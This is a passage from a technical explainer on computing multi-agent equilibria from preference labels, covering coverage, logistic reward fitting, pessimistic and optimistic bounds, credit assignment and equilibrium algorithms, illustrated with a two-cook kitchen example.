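A sensible compromise is to divide the recordings between one-agent changes around several plausible routines and some broadly random play. After fitting the rewards and computing a policy, she can repeat the audit with that policy as the candidate. If the data contain ample information about every single-agent change from it, she can estimate its Nash gap without knowing any true equilibrium. If some changes are missing, a small estimated gap doesn't show that the policy is close to an equilibrium. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an audit of Up and Left would find no record of either player's alternative, so a fixed dataset would leave open whether that pair is an equilibrium.

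### Demonstrations of equilibrium play

If the engineer knew that the recorded cooks were already playing an equilibrium, recordings of Up and Left alone would be enough to identify the equilibrium in the two-game example. The engineer would not need labels or recorded deviations, because they would already know that no cook could gain by changing strategy alone.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies the limits of this approach in two-player zero-sum games. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, copies the experts' action probabilities in each state, but it can fail in states that equilibrium play avoids.

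Their example has three states. In the first, the second player chooses whether the game moves to a harmless state worth 0 or to a contest in which the first player earns 1 by playing skillfully. At equilibrium the second player avoids the contest, so the recordings never show how to play it. A learner that copies the first player therefore has to guess there. The second player can enter the contest and exploit those guesses, even though entering it against a real expert would be a mistake.

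The relevant measure is a coefficient $C_{\max}$, which grows when the data rarely contain states that one player could reach by best responding to some policy, possibly a poor one, while the other player follows the equilibrium. In the worst case, any method that uses only fixed demonstrations needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$. Behaviour cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring factors for the size of the game, so its dependence on $\varepsilon$ is optimal. If the data never contain some of these states, $C_{\max}$ is infinite, and in some games no amount of data reduces the expected gap below $(H-1)/60$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

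Demonstrations therefore also need to cover the states that deviations lead to, but they only need to show what an equilibrium player does there. Preference data must also show the results of the agents' options in those states. A restaurant could collect such demonstrations by starting some shifts in unusual conditions, such as with no clean plates, and letting the expert cooks continue. Finding players who are known to be in equilibrium is harder, because two cooks can work together superbly even when one of them would gain by leaving the sink.

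Another solution is to let the learner ask an expert what to do in any state it reaches. Freihaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this that needs no coverage condition. Its bound on the number of queries is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target gap, compared with $1/\varepsilon^8$ for an earlier method. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the bound by 4 instead of 256. However, the bound also grows with the seventh power of the episode length, and the learner must be able to run the environment.

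### Live comparisons

A learner that can request new comparisons doesn't need to know the equilibrium in advance, because it can request comparisons of deviations from its current behavior. Barakat develops such a method for games in which each player chooses an action from a continuous range, such as the number of minutes a cook spends at the stove. In each round, every player picks a random direction and needs only one comparison, between a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction, while the other players' actions stay fixed. The player then moves in the preferred direction.

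The strongest guarantee applies when all the players' preferences agree with one ordinal potential, the property MAGPIE's convergence proof relies on. Play then converges to the set of Nash equilibria with probability one under further conditions, including smooth payoffs and steps that shrink at a suitable rate. For other games, Barakat proves a weaker result about average performance, with an error bound inversely proportional to how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%. The bound is therefore five times as large for a judge who is right 60% of the time as for a perfect judge, and reaching the same average takes 25 times as many rounds.

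In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let players rank several actions at once. The rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. They aim to make each player's average regret approach zero, where regret is how much more the player would have earned with its best fixed action. When every player achieves this, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

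Rankings cannot identify an equilibrium in general if each one reflects only the current round's payoffs and the judges are fairly consistent. Payoffs can change so quickly that two different histories produce the same rankings on average, and a player that does well in one does badly in the other. If payoffs change slowly, the algorithm can estimate them by pooling recent rankings, counting how often each action beats another, and inverting the logistic formula. In a game, the players can keep payoffs changing slowly by all adjusting their strategies gradually. Payoffs don't need to change slowly if judges rank all the actions by their average payoff so far and the rankings contain a moderate amount of noise.

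As with Bradley–Terry labels, the noise makes it possible to infer the size of payoff differences. Liu and colleagues' error bound contains the factor $\tau(e^{1/\tau}+1)^2$, where $\tau$ measures how noisy the rankings are. The factor is about 14 at $\tau=1$, 44 at $\tau=10$ and almost 50 million at $\tau=0.1$.

Both sets of results concern games whose state does not change, where a player can ask about any action immediately. In a Markov game, a live learner would first have to bring the agents to the state in question. In the kitchen, that would require real shifts in which one cook abandons the sink, and the engineer cannot order such shifts.

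## Fitting a reward model for each agent

Once the recordings pass the coverage audit, the engineer fits a separate reward model for each agent, using only the labels that judges gave on that agent's behalf. In a small problem, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression, which produces a best estimate and a range of plausible rewards. Long episodes usually need a neural network, which can predict the labels well but still give the agents a reward that is hard to learn from.

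### Logistic regression on comparisons

For pair $n$, let $y_{n,i}=1$ if the label for agent $i$ favours $\tau_n$ and $0$ if it favours $\tau_n'$. Suppose, as in the coverage theory, that an episode's total reward is linear in its features, so $R_i(\tau)=\theta_i^\top\psi(\tau)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of all of agent $i$'s labels together is

$$L_i(\theta_i)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\sigma(\theta_i^\top x_n)^{\,y_{n,i}}\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta_i^\top x_n)\big)^{1-y_{n,i}},\qquad x_n=\psi(\tau_n)-\psi(\tau_n')$$

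This is the likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the $\theta_i$ that maximizes it. Statistical software can do this as a logistic regression with the feature differences $x_n$ as inputs and no intercept. The log-likelihood is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

Suppose the second cook has compared 100 pairs of shifts. The first cook is at the stove in every shift, and the second cook is at the sink in one shift of each pair and at the crowded stove in the other. He prefers the sink 73 times. If $\Delta$ is his reward at the sink minus his reward at the stove, the likelihood is $\sigma(\Delta)^{73}(1-\sigma(\Delta))^{27}$. It is highest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.73$, so $\Delta=\ln(73/27)\approx 0.99$, the same value we get by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula.

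With several features, the regression can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose the features are the number of dishes served and the number of collisions. When two shifts differ only by one dish, 73 labels in 100 favour the shift with the extra dish. When one shift has an extra dish and an extra collision, the labels split evenly. The fitted weights are about 1 for a dish and −1 for a collision, so the model predicts that a shift with two extra dishes and one extra collision will be preferred 73% of the time. This prediction relies on the assumption that the effects of dishes and collisions add up. The fit also assumes that every label is honest. Trimmed estimation relaxes that assumption by leaving out the comparisons that fit worst.

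### Optimistic and pessimistic rewards

An equilibrium calculation needs the uncertainty in the estimate as well as the estimate itself, because a cautious learner values the proposed plan at the low end of what the data allow and deviations from it at the high end. With 73 labels out of 100, the standard error of the difference is $1/\sqrt{100\times0.73\times0.27}\approx0.23$. This gives an approximate 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.44, so the second cook gains by leaving the crowded stove even at the lower bound.

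Lopsided labels give less precise estimates. If 95 of 100 labels favour one of the first cook's shifts, the estimated difference is 2.94, but the interval runs from about 2.0 to 3.8, which is twice as wide as the second cook's. Zhang and colleagues limit the size of $\theta_i$, which keeps the estimate finite even if all 100 labels favour the same shift.

For many features at once, they replace the interval with a confidence set around the estimate $\hat\theta_i$:

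$$\Theta_i=\Big\{\theta:\ \|\theta-\hat\theta_i\|_{\Sigma^r_{\mathcal D}}\le C_r\Big\}$$

Here $\Sigma^r_{\mathcal D}$ is the reward matrix from the coverage audit, and the radius $C_r$ grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that the judges compared often and long in the others. The optimistic reward of a joint action at step $h$ is the highest value that any $\theta$ in the set gives it, and the pessimistic reward is the lowest:

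$$\overline r_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta_i}\langle\psi(s,\mathbf a),\theta_h\rangle,\qquad \underline r_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta_i}\langle\psi(s,\mathbf a),\theta_h\rangle$$

The matrix counts every comparison equally, however lopsided its labels, so the radius has to be large enough for the least informative ones.

Choosing the lowest or highest plausible reward separately at each step also discards information about the total. Suppose the labels imply that a two-step episode is worth between 0.6 and 1 in total, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Either step might be worth 0 or 1, so the pessimistic rewards add up to 0 and the optimistic rewards add up to 2, both outside the plausible range for the total.

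Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, a study of single-agent learning, avoid this in their theory by defining the set through totals. With $\hat R$ for the fitted total reward, they keep every $R$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{n}\Big[\big(R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_n')\big)-\big(\hat R(\tau_n)-\hat R(\tau_n')\big)\Big]^2\le b$$

where $b$ sets the level of confidence. Any constant added to the reward cancels, so this set doesn't have the part of the uncertainty that never shrinks in Zhang and colleagues' measure. It is harder to use, because an algorithm has to search over whole reward functions instead of looking up one number per step.

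### Why a good fit can train agents badly

In Overcooked an episode lasts 400 steps, so one label for an agent covers 800 steps of play. A neural network that scores each step can divide the total among them in many ways. For example, in a three-step episode worth 3, rewards of (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 3) predict the same labels.

This freedom is harmless in principle. An agent's value is its expected total reward, so a model that gives every possible episode the right total also gives the right equilibria, wherever it puts the reward within the episode. The difficulty is partly practical, because standard learning algorithms pass value back one step at a time and learn slowly when a single large reward follows hundreds of steps without any. Zhang and colleagues found that networks fitted only to the labels tended to produce such isolated, large rewards.

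Shortcuts are a more serious problem because they make the totals wrong outside the data. Expert teams often begin an episode with a fixed routine, and a network can learn to recognise experts by that routine. If skilled cooks always start by wiping the counter, a network that rewards wiping will predict most labels correctly, but a robot trained on that reward may keep wiping the counter instead of cooking.

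The choice of inputs can also prevent the network from representing the correct reward. In the practical version of Zhang and colleagues' method, each agent's reward depends on the state and that agent's own action, whereas their theory lets it depend on everyone's actions. In the one-decision kitchen, such a network must assign the stove a single value for the first cook, although it is worth 4 to her when she is alone there and 1 when it is crowded. In longer tasks, the next state shows where the other agent went, so the restriction does less harm. Giving the network the joint action is safer when the goal is an equilibrium between agents with different interests.

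### Smoothing the reward over time

Zhang and colleagues' remedy for spikes and shortcuts is a penalty on jumps between adjacent steps. They minimise

$$-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_i(\text{label})\Big]+\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal D}(r)}\;\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big\|r(s_h,\mathbf a_h)-r(s_{h+1},\mathbf a_{h+1})\big\|^2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual fit to the labels, where $P_i$ is the model's probability for agent $i$'s label. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing, and dividing by the variance of the fitted rewards keeps that strength the same whatever their scale. In the three-step example, the penalty before scaling is 0 for (1, 1, 1), 9 for (0, 0, 3) and 18 for (0, 3, 0). The penalty therefore favours flat rewards, and it is half as large for a spike at the end of an episode as for one in the middle.

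Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the penalty on their most varied datasets, with ten runs each. The label loss in the table is the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to the labels. Lower is better, and a model that gave both options equal probability would score 0.693.

| Task | Return without smoothing | Return with smoothing | Label loss, α = 0 | Label loss, α = 1 |
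|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −22.2 ± 0.7 | −20.8 ± 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.361 |
| Reference | −21.9 ± 0.7 | −18.9 ± 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.393 |
| Tag | 30.8 ± 0.6 | 28.9 ± 1.0 | 0.465 | 0.484 |
| Overcooked | 240.0 ± 0.0 | 238.9 ± 3.5 | – | – |

Smoothing improved the policies in Spread and Reference, made them worse in Tag and made little difference in Overcooked. The loss in Tag is about as large as the gain in Spread, relative to the variation between runs. The comparison is also biased towards smoothing, because Zhang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each task. Their default is 0.001 for Overcooked and 1 for the other three.

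In Spread and Reference, the default amount of smoothing made the label predictions slightly worse and the policies better, so choosing between the two models by label loss would have selected the one that produced worse policies. The simulated labels had unusually little noise. A difference of one standard deviation in return decided the label more than 99% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how smoothing works with noisy human judgements.

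The result in Tag probably occurs because the pursuers earn a reward only when they catch their target. The true reward is therefore a spike, and smoothing spreads it over the steps before and after. Any task where the reward comes from a single event, such as serving a dish or dropping a tray, has this problem.

Smoothing can also distort the incentives that define an equilibrium. Suppose a cook gains 3 when he takes his colleague's pan, and the smoothed model gives him 1 for walking over, 1 for taking it and 1 for walking away. A cook who walks over and then changes his mind now earns 1 instead of 0, so the estimated advantage of taking the pan falls from 3 to 2. Comparisons that include such changes of mind would correct the error, but recordings of deviations are often scarce. If the engineer knows that particular events matter, she can give the model a feature for each and leave the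 steps where they occur out of the smoothing penalty.

### Dividing credit within a team

Fitting a reward model for each agent requires estimating how much each agent contributed, unless each agent has its own label and not just a shared team label. The simplest assumption is that the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards, each depending on what one agent observed and did.

Suppose the labels show that two skilled cooks are worth 2 more than two novices. The labels would look the same whether the first cook accounted for all of the difference, the second did, or each contributed 1. Recordings that pair a skilled cook with a novice would distinguish these cases, so varying one agent at a time helps here as it does with coverage.

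Even ideal recordings can't produce a fixed division of credit when the agents' contributions depend on each other. If a dish needs both a cooked meal and a clean plate, washing the plate has value only when the meal is ready. The model then has to take the agents' behavior as a joint input. The division it finds is useful only for training a team, because a cook's share of the credit for a good shift doesn't show what he would gain by behaving differently.

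### The multi-agent preference transformer

*Decoding Global Preferences* introduced the multi-agent preference transformer (MAPT) to infer these contributions from team labels. MAPT builds on the single-agent *Preference Transformer* (2023). A transformer is a neural network that represents each item in a sequence using information from other items. The single-agent model represents each step using the segment up to and including that step, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier.

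MAPT arranges several transformers in a cascade. Kou and colleagues describe it and its simpler rivals with one formula for the score of a segment:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathrm{Agg}\big\{\rho(o_{t,1},a_{t,1}),\dots,\rho(o_{t,N},a_{t,N})\big\}$$

The network $\rho$ scores each agent's observation and action, Agg combines the agents' scores, and $w_t$ weights the steps. The logistic function converts the difference between two segments' scores into the probability of the team label. A plain feed-forward network averages the agents' scores and weights all steps equally. The *Preference Transformer* and a recurrent network (LSTM) also average the agents' scores but learn the step weights. MAPT replaces the average with another transformer, so one agent's contribution can depend on what its teammates are doing.

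According to *Decoding Global Preferences*, this brought substantial improvements in cooperative tasks, and the fitted rewards closely resembled those that experts had designed. Kou and colleagues' results are much less favourable. They built 24 StarCraft datasets from 12 maps, deliberately mixing agents of different skill within each team. For each dataset they fitted the reward models to 500 pairs with scripted labels, and every model received agent-level labels as well as team labels. An offline learning method called ICQ then trained a team on each fitted reward. Averaging their reported returns over the 24 datasets gives:

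| Reward used for training | Average return |
|---|---|
| True reward | 8.9 |
| *Preference Transformer* | 5.5 |
| LSTM | 4.9 |
| MAPT | 4.6 |
| Feed-forward network | 1.4 |

Copying the recorded behaviour, without using a reward, averages 5.3. MAPT beat the *Preference Transformer* on 10 datasets, tied on 2 and lost on 12. Its results also vary widely. On one medium-quality dataset it scored 11.1, compared with 7.7 for ICQ with the true reward, and on another it scored 0.5, compared with 12.5 for the *Preference Transformer*.

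Kou and colleagues attribute the gap to fitting the reward separately from training the policy, and to unstable training. Instability alone can't explain it, because ICQ did far better with the true reward. The fitted rewards must therefore be a large part of the problem. On the two datasets for one map, all four fitted models produced identical average scores, which looks more like a training failure than a fair comparison.

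In the study, MAPT did better at recognising which agents were playing well. Both transformer models mostly separated good players from poor ones, and MAPT did so more clearly than the other. The feed-forward and recurrent networks gave many poor players above-average weight. A model can therefore be useful for sorting recorded behaviour and still give a poor reward for training.

Work since 2025 has relied less on the network alone to assign credit. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a language model to guide credit assignment and trains a scoring model on comparisons between states. These comparisons show when in an episode things went well, which a label on the whole episode can't. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the division of credit into the learner's value function, which yields one reward signal for the team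 and one for each agent. These signals provide separate training targets for the central network that evaluates the team and for the agents' own policies. The paper reports better results than existing methods on simulated robots and StarCraft, but its method learns online. Mu and colleagues avoid the credit-assignment problem by using separate experts, whereas Liu and colleagues still rely on one team label and Bui and colleagues skip the separate reward model.

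### Checks before computing a policy

The usual test of a reward model is how well it predicts labels not used in fitting. The engineer should set aside whole episodes for this, not just pairs. Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, has ten times as many comparisons as episodes, so each episode appears in 20 pairs on average. A random split of those pairs would put the same episodes in both the fitting and test sets.

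A researcher should calculate accuracy separately for each agent and each kind of comparison. Suppose 90% of the test pairs set experts against random play and the other 10% show deviations. A model that gets all of the first group right and guesses on the second will still be right 95% of the time. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the differences in reward between episodes are the right size. Among the pairs where the model predicts a 73% chance that one episode is preferred, about 73% of the labels should favor that episode.

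Next, she can plot the fitted reward over time beside the recordings. A reward that rises before anything useful has happened suggests that the model has learned a shortcut. She can test for this by cutting out the opening routine and checking whether the predicted preferences change. A spike is expected when a dish is served, but it is a warning sign when nothing is happening.

The last check is specific to games. For each agent, the engineer takes pairs of episodes in which only that agent's behaviour differs and compares the predicted gain with the labels. Where there are no labels, she can refit the model several times on resampled data and see how much the predicted gains vary. Yang and colleagues use a group of models in this way, and their learner discounts later rewards more heavily where the models' value estimates disagree most. This is cautious for a single agent, but in a game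 it can understate the gain from a deviation and so overstate a plan's stability. The models can also agree and still be wrong, since all of them may have learned the same shortcut.

Even when errors are unbiased, a search for the best deviation can overstate its gain. If 15 deviations all have a true gain of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.17. When the refitted models differ on whether a deviation yields a gain, the engineer should pass the whole range of estimates to the equilibrium calculation instead of their average.

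## Computing an equilibrium from estimated rewards

The engineer now has a range of plausible rewards for each cook and a record of what followed each joint action. Solving the game as if the best estimate of every reward were true often fails, because the solution depends on behaviour that the recordings don't show.

### Why the best estimates are not enough

Suppose the recordings of the shared worktop show both cooks cleaning and both leaving the mess, but never one cook cleaning alone. The reward model still produces numbers for the missing cases. If it assigns 2 to a cook who leaves the mess while his colleague cleans, stopping appears worse for him than the 3 he gets when both clean. Mutual cleaning then has an estimated Nash gap of 0. The real payoff for stopping alone is 5, so each cook would gain 2 and the real gap is 4.

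The estimated reward for an unrecorded outcome can also be far too high. Suppose the two cooks never stood at the sink together in the data, and a model that has learned to give clean plates a high reward assigns this outcome 6 for each cook. Moving to the stove would give either cook only 4, so neither would move, and the plan looks like the best equilibrium available. In reality, both cooks get 0 at the sink, and each would gain 4 by moving.

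With a single agent, the usual remedy is pessimism, which gives every option the lowest value consistent with the data. In a game, this corrects only the second error. Pessimism also gives unrecorded deviations low values, so a plan looks stable because the data contain no attempts to deviate from it. In the worktop example, a pessimistic value of 0 for leaving the mess alone would make mutual cleaning look even more stable than the guess of 2 did. The engineer should therefore use low values for the plan and high values for deviations from it.

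### Surrogate minimisation

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. For every joint policy $\pi$, it computes a low estimate of what each agent gets by following $\pi$ and a high estimate of what that agent could get by deviating. The sum of the differences is a surrogate for the Nash gap:

$$\widehat G(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)-\underline V_i^{\pi}(s_1)\Big]$$

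The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. For each agent and step, find the lowest and highest reward that the confidence set allows for each joint action.
2. Set all values after the last step to zero.
3. For the low estimate at step $h$, fit a regression to the recorded transitions. The quantity to predict is the low reward plus the low value of the state that followed. Subtract a margin for uncertainty about the transitions.
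4. Average the result over the actions that $\pi$ prescribes. This gives the low value of each state at step $h$, which step $h-1$ then uses.
5. For the high estimate, use the high rewards and add the margin. In each state, average over the other agents' prescribed actions and let agent $i$ take its best action.
6. Return the joint policy with the smallest $\widehat G(\pi)$.

In symbols, steps 3 and 5 give each joint action the values

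$$\underline Q_{h,i}=\max\big\{\langle\psi,\underline w_{h,i}\rangle-b_h,\;0\big\},\qquad \overline Q_{h,i}=\min\big\{\langle\psi,\overline w_{h,i}\rangle+b_h,\;H\big\}$$

where $\psi$ is the feature vector of the state and joint action, and $\underline w_{h,i}$ and $\overline w_{h,i}$ are the regression weights. The limits 0 and $H$ apply because each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The margin is $b_h=C_{\mathbb P}\|\psi\|_{[\Sigma^{\mathbb P}_{\mathcal D,h}]^{-1}}$, a constant times the transition uncertainty from the coverage audit, so it shrinks as records accumulate.

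Because the calculation works backward from the last hour, uncertainty about later states can count against a plan. Suppose washing up for two hours is worth at least 3.8 to the second cook. If he leaves the sink in the first hour, he earns at most 1.2 in that hour and the plates run out. Few recordings show a kitchen without plates, so the engineer can only place the value of his second hour between 0 and 3. The high estimate for leaving is therefore 1.2 + 3 = 4.2, and the surrogate includes a possible gain of 4.2 − 3.8 = 0.4. With middling estimates, such as 1 for the first hour and 1.5 for the second, leaving would be worth only 2.5 and would not count as a gain.

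Zhang and colleagues describe their algorithm as a variant of one in a second 2022 paper by Cui and Du, *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*. They take the bound behind the transition margin from *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, by Zhong, Xiong and co-authors. They add the range of rewards in the first step because preference labels never show a reward directly.

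### An example with one missing cell

Suppose the data determine three cells exactly in the first of the two zero-sum games from the discussion of coverage, and give no information about the fourth. The number in each cell is the row player's reward, and the column player's reward is minus that number.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | unknown, between 0 and 1 |

For each joint action, the next table subtracts the low value of staying from the high value of the best response.

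| Joint action | Row player | Column player | Surrogate | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up, Right | 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Down, Left | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Down, Right | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 2 | 1 |

The algorithm returns Up and Left, which is the equilibrium whatever the missing number is, because both players would have to change their actions to reach the missing cell.

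At Down and Right, the surrogate is twice the true gap. If the missing number is $x$, the row player can gain $1-x$ and the column player can gain $x$, so the true gap is always 1. The surrogate is 2 because it uses $x=0$ for the row player and $x=1$ for the column player, although $x$ cannot be both. This error is safe because it makes the plan look worse than it is.

The same calculation works for players who randomise. If the row player chooses Up with probability $p$ and the column player chooses Left with probability $q$, then

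$$\widehat G=\underbrace{1-\frac{p+q}{2}}_{\text{true gap}}+\underbrace{(1-p)(1-q)}_{\text{chance of the missing cell}}$$

A policy therefore pays for missing data in proportion to how often it leads to the missing cell.

### Why the output is close to an equilibrium

The guarantee assumes that every low estimate is at or below the true value and every high estimate is at or above it. Zhang and colleagues prove by backward induction that this holds with high probability. The induction starts after the last step, where all values are zero. If the estimates at step $h+1$ are on the correct side, so are the regression targets at step $h$. The margin covers the regression's error, so the estimates at step $h$ are also on the correct side.

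Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the algorithm returns, $\pi^*$ for a Nash equilibrium, $U_{\mathcal D}$ for the uncertainty measure from the coverage audit and $C$ for the larger of the two constants that scale the reward and transition uncertainty. Then

$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\widehat G(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\widehat G(\pi^*)\;\le\;4mC\max_{i,\pi_i}U_{\mathcal D}(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})$$

The first inequality holds for each agent. The surrogate overestimates what the agent could get by deviating and underestimates what it gets by staying, so the difference between the two estimates is at least the agent's true gain from deviating.

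The second holds because $\hat\pi$ minimizes the surrogate over all joint policies, including $\pi^*$, so we don't need to know which policy $\pi^*$ is.

For the third, the low value of $\pi^*$ is at most $2C\,U_{\mathcal D}(\pi^*)$ below its true value. The high value of agent $i$'s best response is above its true value by at most $2C$ times the uncertainty of some unilateral deviation from $\pi^*$. The rest of the surrogate is the true Nash gap of $\pi^*$, which is zero. Each of the $m$ agents therefore contributes at most $4C$ times the largest uncertainty of any unilateral deviation. Zhang and colleagues' printed theorem omits the factor $m$, but the sum over agents requires it, and Nika and colleagues include it in their corresponding bounds.

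The argument works for every equilibrium of a game, so the bound depends on the one that the data cover best. The algorithm also tends to find that one. In the game with the stove and the sink, both splits of the work have a true gap of zero, so their surrogates differ only in uncertainty. If the first cook usually had the stove in the recordings, the algorithm will probably assign it to her again, even if everyone would prefer the opposite split or a coin toss. An engineer who cares which equilibrium she gets could choose the policy with the highest welfare among those whose surrogate is below some tolerance.

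### Using one reward for both sides of a comparison

The surrogate bounds the plan and the deviation separately, which discards information about how their rewards are related. Suppose the labels show that the second cook always gets exactly 1 less for leaving the sink than for staying, but his reward for staying could be anywhere between 2 and 4. His reward for leaving is then between 1 and 3. The separate bounds allow a gain from leaving of up to 3 − 2 = 1, although he loses 1 by leaving under every plausible reward function.

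Preference data often have this form because labels determine differences better than levels. A tighter surrogate uses the same reward parameters $\theta_i$ for both values and looks for the parameters that make the gain largest:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\theta_i\in\Theta_i}\Big[V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(\theta_i)-V_i^{\pi}(\theta_i)\Big]$$

In the example, this gives the second cook a gain of 0 because his best response is to stay. If the true reward lies in the confidence set, the first two inequalities of the proof still hold. This surrogate also avoids the part of the reward uncertainty that more labels never reduce.

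Nika and colleagues use a single set of reward parameters on both sides in their algorithm for unilateral coverage. They search the confidence set for rewards that make the gap large and keep separate margins for the transitions. Finding the worst reward is harder than looking up the highest and lowest values for each joint action, so they use an approximate gradient method.

### Why searching for a Nash equilibrium is hard

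Computing the surrogate for one joint policy takes only one evaluation and one single-agent optimisation for each agent. The last step is the obstacle because it compares all joint policies. Suppose two cooks each choose between the stove and the sink in 10 possible kitchen states over 5 steps. A joint policy without randomness then consists of 100 binary choices, which gives $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible policies. Allowing randomised policies makes the set infinite. Nika and colleagues' Nash algorithms also loop over every joint policy in which agents act independently, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their exact algorithm "is not computationally efficient".

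A better search algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem in general. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) note in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in games with a single decision. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. No known algorithm solves the hardest of these problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Better data would not help, because finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when all the rewards are known exactly.

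Equilibria are easier to compute in some games. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) note in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* that simple learning rules lead to a Nash equilibrium in a one-decision, two-player zero-sum game. In cooperative games, an engineer can maximise the team reward instead.

### What the coarse correlated equilibrium makes easier

The source of the difficulty is visible in a game with one decision. Let $x(\mathbf a)$ be the probability of joint action $\mathbf a$ and $u_i(\mathbf a)$ agent $i$'s payoff. The condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium is that, for every agent $i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$,

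$$\sum_{\mathbf a}x(\mathbf a)\big[u_i(\mathbf a)-u_i(a_i',\mathbf a_{-i})\big]\ge 0$$

These inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can solve them. The two-cook example has four unknown probabilities and four inequalities. The engineer can also find the solution with the highest total reward by making total reward the program's objective. A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the same inequalities, and the agents must also choose independently, so that $x(\mathbf a)=x_1(a_1)\cdots x_m(a_m)$. These products make the problem nonlinear and, in general, hard to solve.

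The linear program becomes impractical with many agents because it has one unknown for each joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions. *Refined Sample Complexity* calls the corresponding growth in data requirements the "curse of multi-agents".

*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) belongs to a line of work in which each agent tracks only its own actions rather than every combination of the agents' actions. Ten agents with five actions each then have 50 quantities to update in total.

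In a game with many steps, an algorithm can solve for a coarse correlated equilibrium one step at a time, starting from the last. According to Farina and colleagues, this is tractable if policies may vary with the time step. If a policy must apply the same rule whenever a state recurs, the problem is PPAD-complete even with two players, two actions each and only one player influencing the transitions. Games with fixed-length episodes are tractable because their policies already depend on the step.

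### Solving each stage with Optimistic Hedge

Nika and colleagues use this approach for preference data. At each step and state, the estimated rewards plus the values of the next states define a one-decision game, which they call a stage game. The algorithm simulates the agents playing this game repeatedly with a learning rule called Optimistic Hedge, then moves back one step.

In ordinary Hedge, each agent starts with equal probabilities and updates them after every round $t$:

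$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_i^{t}(a)\,e^{\eta u_i^t(a)}$$

Here $u_i^t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the others' current policies, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Optimistic Hedge replaces $u_i^t$ with $2u_i^t-u_i^{t-1}$, which is what the next payoff would be if the latest change repeated. In the game with the stove and the sink, each cook's colleague is at first equally likely to be in either place, so the expected payoff is 2.5 for the stove and 1 for the sink. One update of ordinary Hedge with $\eta=0.1$ raises the probability of the stove from 50% to about 54%.

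If both cooks start with the same probabilities, those probabilities move together towards 80%, the equilibrium where each cook randomises and gets only 1.6. A small initial difference would usually lead to one of the splits instead. The learning rule removes the incentive to deviate but doesn't select for high welfare.

After $T_2$ rounds, the average of the joint policies is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the stage game. In Nika and colleagues' bound for the whole game, this adds a term proportional to $Hn^2/T_2$ for $n$ agents to the errors from limited or corrupted data. The bound omits a factor of $(\log T_2)^4$, which is about 36,000 at a million rounds. Yorulmaz and Basar improve the best earlier rate for Markov games from $(\log T)^5/T$ to $(\log T)/T$. Ignoring constants, the two rates are about 0.5 and 0.000014 at a million rounds. They assume that each agent can obtain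 exact average rewards and transitions, so their result speeds up the computation but doesn't address missing data.

Anyone implementing Nika and colleagues' method has to fill in some details, because the printed pseudocode computes each agent's payoffs once, before the rounds begin, and updates with ordinary Hedge, without the forecast. The implementation has to recompute the payoffs in every round. If they stayed fixed at their values against another cook who chooses at random, both cooks would learn to go to the stove, where the Nash gap is 2.

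A more serious problem is that agents in the stage game learn which actions to play only from the low, pessimistic estimates. The high estimates measure the gain from deviating, but they don't affect what the agents learn. The agents can therefore settle on a plan that looks stable because the data don't include deviations from it.

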